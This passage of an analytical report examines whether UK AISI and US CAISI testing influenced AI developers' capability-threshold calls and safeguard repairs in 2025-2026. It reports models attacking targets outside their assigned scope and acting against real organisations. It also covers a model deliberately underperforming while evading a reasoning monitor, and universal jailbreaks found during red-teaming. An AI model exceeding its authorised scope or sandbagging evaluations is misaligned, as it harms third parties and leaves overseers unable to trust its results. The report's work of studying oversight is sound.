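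Neither range had a security team. UK AISI acknowledged that Zero Energy had other limits too, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, and one of Windows' standard protections was off. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended, though no login credentials. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

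The lack of internet access probably also held the models back. UK AISI ran Zero Energy offline, although it had previously tested models "with access to the open internet", according to the *Incident Report* it wrote after agents in a July test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Testing offline is safer, but a model that can't look things up may do worse than an attacker's copy with internet access. UK AISI described the Zero Energy results as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It had also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

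### The effect of the computing budget

UK AISI tracks the pace of progress with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human experts' working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the best models' horizon on cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, a rate at which the horizon would grow nearly sixfold in a year instead of nearly threefold.

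Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by so much that AISI could no longer measure either model well. The suite had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of them. A doubling time can help a developer decide how early to prepare safeguards for the next model, but it can't establish whether a particular model is above or below a threshold.

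These estimates depend heavily on how many tokens the testers allow, as UK AISI and Irregular had already noted in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. In July, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, so a doubling time of five months at the lower limit would shorten to about three.

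In AISI's data, a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones most relevant to a severe threshold. No model that UK AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded ten failures out of ten for a model that could sometimes complete the whole attack.

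Extra computing doesn't raise scores on every test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. UK AISI reports that every model stopped improving on the medical benchmark within its usual token budget, and suspects that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work. The evaluator METR (2026) sensibly concludes from this kind of pattern that a raw score is enough if more computing hardly changes it, but that otherwise the metric has to account for the computing used.

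A government institute can afford large budgets. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. Time is a harder constraint, because the same run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before the model's release, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. A model as slow as GPT-6 Astra could complete only about two consecutive runs in four days, so testers would have to do many runs in parallel. If a developer allows only a few days, the institute may have to choose between a small budget and few runs.

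### A test of what a model does without permission

In September 2026 UK AISI published a different kind of test, which measured how often a model would attack targets outside its assigned scope. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute ran the model in a simulation with the model's cyber classifiers switched off. It completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

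UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed such an attack. The main doubt about the results is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed it was in a simulation.

These rates measure how often a model attacks without permission, not how skilled it is at attacking. GPT-5.5 had a rate of zero, but it had already finished The Last Ones when testers told it to attack. A capability threshold concerns what a model could do in the wrong hands, so a low rate of unsanctioned attacks is poor evidence that the model is below the threshold. A high rate is stronger evidence of capability, since a model can't complete an attack that is beyond its abilities. A high rate also gives the developer a reason to strengthen its monitoring and the barriers around the model, whatever it decides about the threshold.

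### CAISI's public reports

CAISI's public evaluations are detailed, but few help explain an American developer's decision about whether its model has reached a capability threshold. In May 2026 CAISI reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The evaluation used nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the cyber benchmark, DeepSeek's model scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

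CAISI combined the benchmarks with a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI converts ability into a rating, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 was rated 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro had matched models that were only two months old.

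The comparison is a good argument for outside testing. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance and included tasks that weren't public, which made it harder for either side to pick flattering results. But DeepSeek wanted its model to look strong. A developer hoping to stay below a capability threshold has the opposite incentive, and could make its model look less capable by using easy tests or a small budget.

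In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI gave the model 10 attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens each. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks about exploiting flaws in browser software, it scored 32%. The institutes called these findings preliminary, partly because the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run. Earlier reports covered two other Chinese models, and NIST found Kimi K2 Thinking only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1.

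In all four reports the American models serve mainly as a comparison. The joint reports of late 2024 appear to be the only ones CAISI has published on American models before their release, although it has carried out many more assessments. OpenAI said in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that CAISI had been evaluating its models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities for more than a year. Those results may well have influenced decisions about capability thresholds, but outsiders can't compare the two.

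### Why a score cannot settle a threshold call

Thresholds describe real-world harm, so testers can measure only a safe substitute for it. UK AISI doesn't test models on real companies' networks to see how much damage they do, and its autonomy tests use simplified versions of tasks such as a model copying itself across computers.

The gap is probably wider in biology and chemistry. UK AISI has found that some models outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. But the novice in OpenAI's High threshold would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, so a developer has to estimate how much of the novice's difficulty comes from a lack of knowledge.

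OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity shows that a test result can need much interpretation even when the test closely resembles the threshold. According to OpenAI's account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, a model reaches the threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

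Zero Energy was close to the second condition. The testers gave the models a goal and no hints, and the models formed hypotheses and built their own tools, which UK AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. Some coverage, such as CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, treated this as support for OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical. A sceptic could object that the attack wasn't complete, because the models started with access they should have had to gain themselves, and that a network with no security team doesn't count as hardened. The test can't settle either objection, because both are about what OpenAI's wording means.

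Irregular's tests of the same model could support a less worrying conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tasks against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, again with no planted weakness. GPT-6 Astra did much better than the older model in the easy, medium and hard tiers but solved no challenges in the top tier, Elite. A developer that wanted a rating below Critical could have emphasised that failure. OpenAI used benchmarks and experts' judgment to rate the model Critical before its September release, so UK AISI's December report came too late to inform that decision.

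A developer could limit its own discretion by promising in advance to treat a model as Critical if it finished a particular cyber range in half its runs. An institute's result would then have a predictable effect. But the rule would soon go out of date, since ranges have become too easy for models within months, and a developer might be tempted to train its next model to finish in just under half its runs. Relying on judgment avoids both problems but lets the developer decide after it has seen the scores.

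If a model fails simple hacking tasks despite a large budget and good elicitation, it almost certainly can't carry out a serious attack. In November 2024 UK AISI published a template for making this kind of "inability" argument. A high score on the same tasks doesn't prove that a model can carry out such an attack, because real targets are harder. The best models now pass nearly all of the institute's older tasks, so those tasks can rarely show inability, and developers have to rely more on harder cyber ranges or on precaution. AISI cautions that its trend data can't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

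### Influence before a result arrives

An institute's methods can also influence a developer's decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold, even if the institute never tests that model. Suppose a developer's staff become concerned when a model can complete hacking tasks that would take an expert a full working day. With 2.5 million tokens per task, they might measure a time horizon of 2 hours and see no problem. If they follow UK AISI's published advice and allow 50 million, they might measure 14 hours for the same model. The advice would then have changed their decision, and the system card might not mention the institute's influence.

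UK AISI clearly intends its budget finding to be used this way. It warned that low-budget tests could distort decisions on whether to release a model, as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported on 3 July. It also says that leading AI providers are already adopting more robust evaluation and reporting practices. That is plausible, but the institute didn't name the companies or show that its work had led them to change their tests. Irregular, which helped produce the first finding, also tests models for OpenAI, so the idea could have reached developers by more than one route.

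The design of a range can have a similar effect. By choosing which protections to include in Zero Energy, UK AISI and the NCSC defined "hardened" in practice. A developer can reject that definition, but it would have to explain which missing protection would have stopped the model. The timing of the institute's tests matters too. In October 2024 AISI said that significant updates to a model after release could justify another test, and the newer Mythos checkpoint later produced a substantially different result under the same model name. A developer that also retested after significant updates would reconsider more often whether its models had reached a threshold.

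UK AISI may spread its methods most widely through its software. It released Inspect, its platform for running evaluations, for free in 2024 (*Fourth progress report*, 2024). CAISI used Inspect's built-in agent, the program that lets a model use tools and work in steps, to test DeepSeek V4 Pro. Shared software makes results easier to compare and repeat, but also less independent. UK AISI acknowledges that the simple agent in its time-horizon tests lowers success rates. If a developer and both institutes used similarly simple agents, they could all underestimate a model for the same reason and wrongly agree that it fell short of a threshold.

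## Threshold calls traced through system cards

A developer would most likely say in a model's system card if a government finding had changed or helped justify a threshold call. No developer clearly said this about the best-known calls made between May 2025 and September 2026. Institutes could also have influenced some calls more than others, because developers declared some thresholds reached on suspicion alone and in other cases decided that a model had not reached the threshold.

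### Thresholds declared as a precaution

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3, the safeguards it had designed for models that could seriously help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. It hadn't established that Opus 4 was that capable, but applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule this out, as it had done for earlier models. Both institutes tested Opus 4 before its release. Anthropic only mentioned the testing in the system card and didn't give their findings, so this case is graded "no visible effect".

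OpenAI reasoned in much the same way about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. On 17 July 2025 it treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no direct evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had already set out plans for stronger safeguards in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

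OpenAI later gave examples of its work with the institutes, describing security tests of its products and joint attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse. Neither was meant to establish whether the underlying model met the High threshold, so the grade for ChatGPT agent is also "no visible effect".

In February 2026 OpenAI applied the High level in cybersecurity for the first time, to its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It again did so as a precaution, without proof that the model had reached that level. OpenAI does not appear to have credited either institute with a finding that led to the decision, so this case gets the same grade, though with less certainty.

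Outsiders can't fill the gaps from UK AISI's own publications. AISI's blog has reports on two individual models from late 2024, then none on an individual model's dangerous capabilities until its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. All three precautionary calls were made between those dates. AISI published tests of three Claude models in November 2025, but those measured alignment, not dangerous capabilities.

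If a developer has already treated a model as over the threshold as a precaution, proof of danger can't change that decision, and a reassuring result may not change it either. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer applies stronger safeguards whenever it sees at least a 5% chance that a model is over the threshold, and currently puts that chance at 40%. The safeguards already apply, and a reassuring result would change that only if it lowered the estimate below 5%.

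Suppose also that a model that is over the threshold would still fail the institute's test 20% of the time, while a model below the threshold would fail it 95% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is over the threshold becomes:

(0.40 × 0.20) / (0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.95) = 12%

The chance is still above 5%, so the safeguards stay. A second failure, on an independent test of the same quality, would lower it to about 3%, and the developer could then drop them. But two tests that use the same software may miss the same things, in which case the second failure should count for less.

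OpenAI was still making precautionary calls in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry after it scored above the company's guideline on three of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. On one of those three, the model exceeded the 80% guideline only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised its score from 63% to 90%. OpenAI also suspected that two of the four tests had become too easy to be informative.

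OpenAI left open the possibility that laboratory studies with real people would change its conclusion. A government study could therefore change that conclusion, but only by showing that the model helped novices much less than OpenAI feared.

### Calls that a model fell short

An institute has more room to influence a developer that has decided a model is below a threshold, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The company concluded that the model had reached the lower alert threshold for cyberattacks but none of its critical capability levels. A model between the alert threshold and the critical level is a good candidate for a second opinion, since better elicitation might show that it reaches the critical level. Google had given UK AISI early access but does not appear to have tied its conclusion to anything UK AISI found, so the grade is again a tentative "no visible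 effect".

Anthropic made a closer call in June 2026, when it published a joint system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and judged that neither had crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups, so it had to decide whether that help extended to novel weapons of much greater destructive power. A government weapons specialist might well have something to add on that question.

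The only government test with a public date that included Mythos 5 was a cyber test UK AISI ran on 28 July. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 accounted for most of those actions. The test couldn't have informed the June call, which concerned biological weapons and came seven weeks earlier. That call therefore also gets "no visible effect", though earlier unpublished tests could change that.

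The US government intervened over access to these two models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Anthropic had revoked access to both because of a rare directive from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. The administration was also pressing OpenAI over GPT-5.6. A single unnamed source said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, and that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had capabilities like those of Mythos.

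OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, the level it had first applied in February. Officials worried about the model's capabilities pushed to limit its release, and the published rating didn't rise to Critical. They had little reason to care about the rating if they could limit the release. This kind of pressure may be the strongest influence a government has without a statute, but it came from a cabinet secretary, and Axios' account doesn't establish that a CAISI test result prompted it.

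OpenAI made several other decisions of this kind in September 2026. It judged that GPT-6 Astra fell short of Critical in biology because the model missed OpenAI's guideline on each of four tests of biological prediction. OpenAI had set most of those guidelines through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admitted that this was difficult. The non-profit SecureBio also tested versions of Astra, including one that OpenAI trained not to refuse, and on some biological tests they got the highest scores SecureBio had yet recorded. OpenAI published those scores and did not change its rating.

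OpenAI also judged that Astra was below the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Outsiders can't easily check this judgment. One test used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, and another required the model to write code for OpenAI's hardware. UK AISI couldn't repeat either test unless OpenAI shared the code or the machines, so its staff were mostly limited to arguing about what the scores meant.

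On 22 September, OpenAI relied on its automated tests to rate two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, High in cybersecurity but below Critical. On a set of recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6 Sol produced working exploits at most 5.5% of the time, compared with 31.5% for Astra. OpenAI did not credit any government test in its account of the decision.

### A model with no hacking threshold to cross

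Claude Mythos Preview is an awkward case because Anthropic's framework had no formal capability threshold for hacking, the skill that caused the most alarm. The framework covered chemical and biological weapons and certain risks from AI autonomy, and Anthropic assessed hacking separately. In April 2026 the company still withheld Mythos Preview from general release, and gave a limited group of organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in important software.

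UK AISI's cyber tests that month supported Anthropic's caution, but they couldn't change a threshold call on hacking because Anthropic's framework had no hacking threshold. The grade is therefore "no visible effect", which is no reflection on the quality of the tests or Anthropic's willingness to listen. If a developer's framework leaves out a danger, even very good tests of that danger can't affect a formal rating. They can still influence release decisions or persuade the developer to add a threshold later.

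### How OpenAI came to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra has the most detailed public record. The company reached its initial view on the evening of 6 August 2026 and announced the next day that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. It based this on expert assessments and on internal evaluations from the previous few days. OpenAI also wrote in the announcement that it "will work with relevant government agencies" to test the model's capabilities.

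The future tense strongly suggests that neither institute had yet completed such a test. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported that OpenAI had reached its view after internal evaluations, but that account came from OpenAI, so it adds little independent support.

As a result of the August announcement, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, including training. OpenAI was therefore already applying many of the precautions a Critical rating would require by the time a government result could have arrived. A worrying result could have made it more confident but would have added few new obligations.

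OpenAI remained unsure for some weeks, and on 18 August its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra Critical, the first model to receive that rating. OpenAI became more confident during those two weeks, and a government result could in principle have contributed.

In its published explanation, OpenAI wrote that it had gathered more evidence and run additional evaluations. It described benchmarks and expert-led assessments but did not mention either institute. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that day that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Her description closely matches the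 first of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical.

OpenAI's specialists had direct evidence for that condition. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, some common research tools and a goal, but were not allowed to offer it ideas. After 29 hours, it had found unknown flaws and built a working exploit. The specialists then realised that their version lacked some of the commercial product's protections. Astra adapted its exploit to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it took less than 12 hours to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system.

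A sceptic could object that one browser and one operating system are not the "many" critical systems described in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had other evidence, including a test in which Astra broke through 10 of 22 software barriers similar to those in OpenAI's own systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke through one. The rating still required judgment, and OpenAI chose the stricter rating when it could have argued for waiting.

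Irregular was the only outside body that OpenAI credited with testing Astra's hacking ability. Irregular's partly reassuring results didn't outweigh what OpenAI's own specialists had seen.

### What UK AISI contributed to the Astra card

OpenAI published the system card on 3 September. It includes results from UK AISI on Astra's alignment and on its monitorability, which is how well a monitoring system could detect misbehaviour.

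In the alignment test, UK AISI gave Astra difficult cyber tasks in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. UK AISI later published a higher figure, 29.2%, presumably because it used different conditions or counted differently. Other AI models generated the responses of the computers that Astra attacked, so a successful attack in this setting is much weaker evidence of hacking skill than one on a working network.

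UK AISI found in its monitorability tests that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was less than 4 minutes. Astra was also much better at following instructions about what its written reasoning should look like. OpenAI cited the mathematics result to support its own finding that Astra could do more without visible reasoning.

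This is the closest the card comes to naming a UK AISI result as an input. The result supported OpenAI's conclusion that Astra had become harder to monitor, which is a serious admission but is not tied to a capability threshold.

The finding bears indirectly on the thresholds. OpenAI's decisions that Astra fell short in biology and self-improvement relied on low scores, and a model that can control its written reasoning could do badly on purpose without being caught. OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to underperform and hide the fact. On one test, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Nothing suggests that Astra underperformed deliberately on the tests behind the threshold decisions. But UK AISI's results are a reason to trust low scores less, and OpenAI did not say whether it had discounted its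 scores for that reason.

### Did government results reach OpenAI before the call?

OpenAI had published at least some of UK AISI's results by 3 September, and it probably received some before it announced the Critical rating on 1 September. It gave no dates for UK AISI's tests, although it disclosed that another outside tester, Apollo Research, had three days for testing. UK AISI modelled its alignment test on recent cases in which AI models had attacked real open-source projects. One of UK AISI's own tests went wrong in a similar way on 28 July, so UK AISI probably did most of its work on Astra in August.

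There is no sign, however, that UK AISI had measured Astra's hacking ability by then. In the card, UK AISI mentioned a method for monitoring models that it planned to use during cyber evaluations, which suggests that at least some of those evaluations were still to come. It also said its time had been limited and it hadn't finished testing how well monitors could follow Astra through longer tasks.

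UK AISI and OpenAI both had practical reasons to delay a dangerous cyber test. AISI had to deal with the July incident, and on 1 October it was still describing security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. OpenAI had promised in August to give outside testers recommended security controls for high-risk work.

OpenAI may have received a private test result from the government, since it had said it would work with government agencies and CAISI can test in classified settings. But by late August OpenAI had working exploits against a browser and an operating system, and it would probably have rated Astra Critical without any help. The decision of 1 September is therefore labelled "no visible effect", with more confidence than was possible in the earlier cases.

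UK AISI's public report on Astra's unsanctioned attacks appeared on 28 September, 27 days after OpenAI's decision. The 29 September entry in OpenAI's log of changes to the system card concerns only a new product. The report could hardly have raised the rating, because Critical is already the highest level. UK AISI's Zero Energy results in December partly confirmed OpenAI's decision.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the tests that did stop a release

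A release decision can change without any new threshold call. On 28 September, the day UK AISI's report came out, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI attributed the decision to its own alignment tests.

UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra for much the same fault a few weeks earlier. Its findings may have made OpenAI take the problem more seriously or given the company an idea for a test for the next model, but no public evidence shows either. OpenAI also had a strong reason of its own to take the problem seriously, because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July.

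After that attack, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model had to pass before employees could use it widely. OpenAI has decided in advance to hold back a model that fails these tests, but it can choose whether to act on a bad result from UK AISI. If OpenAI made passing an institute's test a condition for release, that test could block a model's release without any new law. OpenAI has not announced such an arrangement.

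### What a system card can leave out

Developers decide what goes into a system card, and they have a model to sell. In its summary of the Astra card, OpenAI claimed that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked off-limits systems in 55% of runs and Astra never did. In UK AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Astra at staying within scope.

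OpenAI published UK AISI's attack figures for Astra but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers of the card on 3 September could not see this conflict. It became visible on 28 September, when AISI reported that Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The omission may not have been deliberate, since UK AISI may not have tested the older model when the card appeared. But it shows why an institute's freedom to publish matters even when a developer includes the institute's results.

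OpenAI's card also gives only a summary of an internal report on Astra's safeguards, leaving out details that could help attackers. The full report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision to release the model. The public would not know if the full report cites government findings. Any such findings would more likely concern the release than the Critical rating, since the report is about safeguards.

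The absence of government findings from a system card is better evidence in some cases than in others that they didn't matter. In the Astra card, OpenAI named several outside testers and described their findings, including unfavorable ones. It would have had little reason to leave out a government test that supported its Critical rating, unless the result was classified. Anthropic mentioned government testing of Opus 4 but gave no findings, so readers can infer almost nothing about whether those findings mattered.

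The table gives a grade for each case. The grades marked "tentative" are those that an unpublished test, or more detail about a known test, could most easily overturn.

| Decision and date | What an institute tested | Developer's main stated reason | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 released under ASL-3, May 2025 | Both institutes tested it before release; findings not public | Anthropic could no longer rule out the dangerous capability | No visible effect |
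| ChatGPT agent High in biology, July 2025 | Safeguards and product security | Precaution, without direct evidence of severe help to novices | No visible effect |
| Gemini 3 Pro below every critical capability level, November 2025 | UK AISI had early access; findings not public | Google DeepMind's tests fell short of the critical levels | No visible effect (tentative) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity, February 2026 | No government result publicly tied to the decision | Precaution | No visible effect (tentative) |
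| Claude Mythos Preview kept from general release, April 2026 | UK AISI tested hacking ability and published in April | Hacking ability, for which Anthropic had no formal threshold | No visible effect on a threshold call |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 below CB-2, June 2026 | UK AISI included Mythos 5 in a cyber test in July | Anthropic judged that the help they could give fell short of its threshold for novel weapons | No visible effect (tentative) |
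| GPT-6 Astra possibly Critical in cybersecurity, 7 August 2026 | OpenAI was still planning government tests | Internal evaluations and expert assessments | No visible effect |
| GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, 1 September 2026 | UK AISI tested alignment and monitorability, probably in August; it published cyber range results in December | Benchmarks and working exploits against hardened software | No visible effect at the time; partial confirmation in December |
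| GPT-6 Sol and Luna below Critical in cybersecurity, 22 September 2026 | No government test credited | OpenAI's automated tests | No visible effect (tentative) |
| GPT-6.1 Astra release shelved, September 2026 | No government test credited | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Not a threshold call |

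## Safeguards repaired after government testing

Developers rarely link a threshold decision to a government finding, but they have been much more open about safeguards. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of flaws the institutes had found and the repairs that followed. Both accounts dealt largely with jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to help with requests it is supposed to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of such requests, so a single one can undo most of a safeguard's protection.

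### OpenAI's repairs in 2025

CAISI's best-documented finding concerned ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI used early access to learn how the product worked, and later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. Under certain circumstances, these could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

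CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After more work, it built a demonstration attack that succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This didn't delay a release because the product was already public. The flaws endangered users' accounts but were unrelated to OpenAI's reason for treating the agent as High, which was the possibility that it could help a novice make a biological weapon.

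From May 2025, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and it continued through both launches, in July and August. The two teams met roughly once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would try again. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product's configuration, fix how it enforced its policies and retrain some of its classifiers. OpenAI did not say how long these repairs took or whether every report led to one, and it did not mention delaying either launch.

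OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes, model versions with some guardrails removed and the written reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. An outsider would not have had this help and would have found some of the flaws much harder to discover. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Developing a universal attack then required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker and eventually banned the account. UK AISI was not solely responsible for the improvement, since OpenAI also ran three testing campaigns that totalled more than 5,000 hours.

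### A redesign at Anthropic

The two institutes also tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of several versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Government testers found flaws before and after deployment. Anthropic patched some of them individually, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards to remove the underlying weakness. This is the largest change either company described. When it published the account, Anthropic was still using another recent jailbreak to improve its defences.

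Anthropic did not say which institute found which flaw, how long the repairs took or whether it delayed a release to make them. But its account does include government findings, which the system card for Opus 4 did not. Outsiders had to wait nearly four months to learn that the institutes had been attacking the model's classifiers before its release.

Anthropic also credited the institutes with identifying areas where its threat models might need more evidence. A threat model describes how someone could use an AI system to cause harm, and capability thresholds depend on these descriptions. Anthropic's statement is the closest either company comes in these accounts to saying that an institute influenced how it judges danger. Anthropic gave no example, so readers cannot tell whether the advice affected a threshold decision.

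The institutes confirmed both accounts only in general terms. AISI and NIST welcomed them and referred readers to the companies' websites for details. This is good evidence that the repairs happened, since the testers could have objected to a false account, but weaker evidence of how complete the repairs were.

### Two OpenAI models in 2026

In the spring of 2026, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, the company called its safeguards the "strongest set" it had released. That may well be true, but UK AISI couldn't verify how effective the final version was.

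UK AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, and expected further testing to find similar ones, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the reported attacks before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* says the company also retests after each repair. The company had used more than 700,000 hours of computing, or about 80 years on a single Nvidia A100 chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It continued to test the safeguards during a preview period, which presumably let it make further repairs without postponing the preview.

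An independent test from 29 July suggests that the repaired safeguards were fairly strong. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get each of four models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models. The result is consistent with UK AISI's expectation of further jailbreaks, since $14,000 would hardly deter a well-funded group. The test also can't show how much UK AISI's reports strengthened GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards.

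| Safeguards tested | Who found the flaws | Speed of repair | Did release wait? | Who confirms the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent's product security, July 2025 | CAISI | One business day | No, the product was already public | OpenAI; NIST in general terms |
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, biological misuse, from May 2025 | UK AISI | Not stated; the teams met about weekly | No delay reported | OpenAI; AISI in general terms |
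| Anthropic's classifiers, to September 2025 | Both institutes, without separate credit | Not stated | No delay reported | Anthropic; both institutes in general terms |
| GPT-5.5, cyber misuse, 2026 | UK AISI | Not stated | No delay reported | UK AISI could not verify the final version |
| GPT-5.6, cyber misuse, 2026 | UK AISI | Before release, according to OpenAI | No delay attributed to the flaws | OpenAI |

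### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), made a broader claim in *Our 2025 year in review*, writing that biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities". This fits the companies' own accounts, but he didn't say how many vulnerabilities they had repaired. The annual report of the institute's parent department, DSIT (2026), is less helpful on this point. In it, the permanent secretary summed up the institute's year by its activity: more than 30 models tested, access agreements with the major developers and over 100 technical staff.

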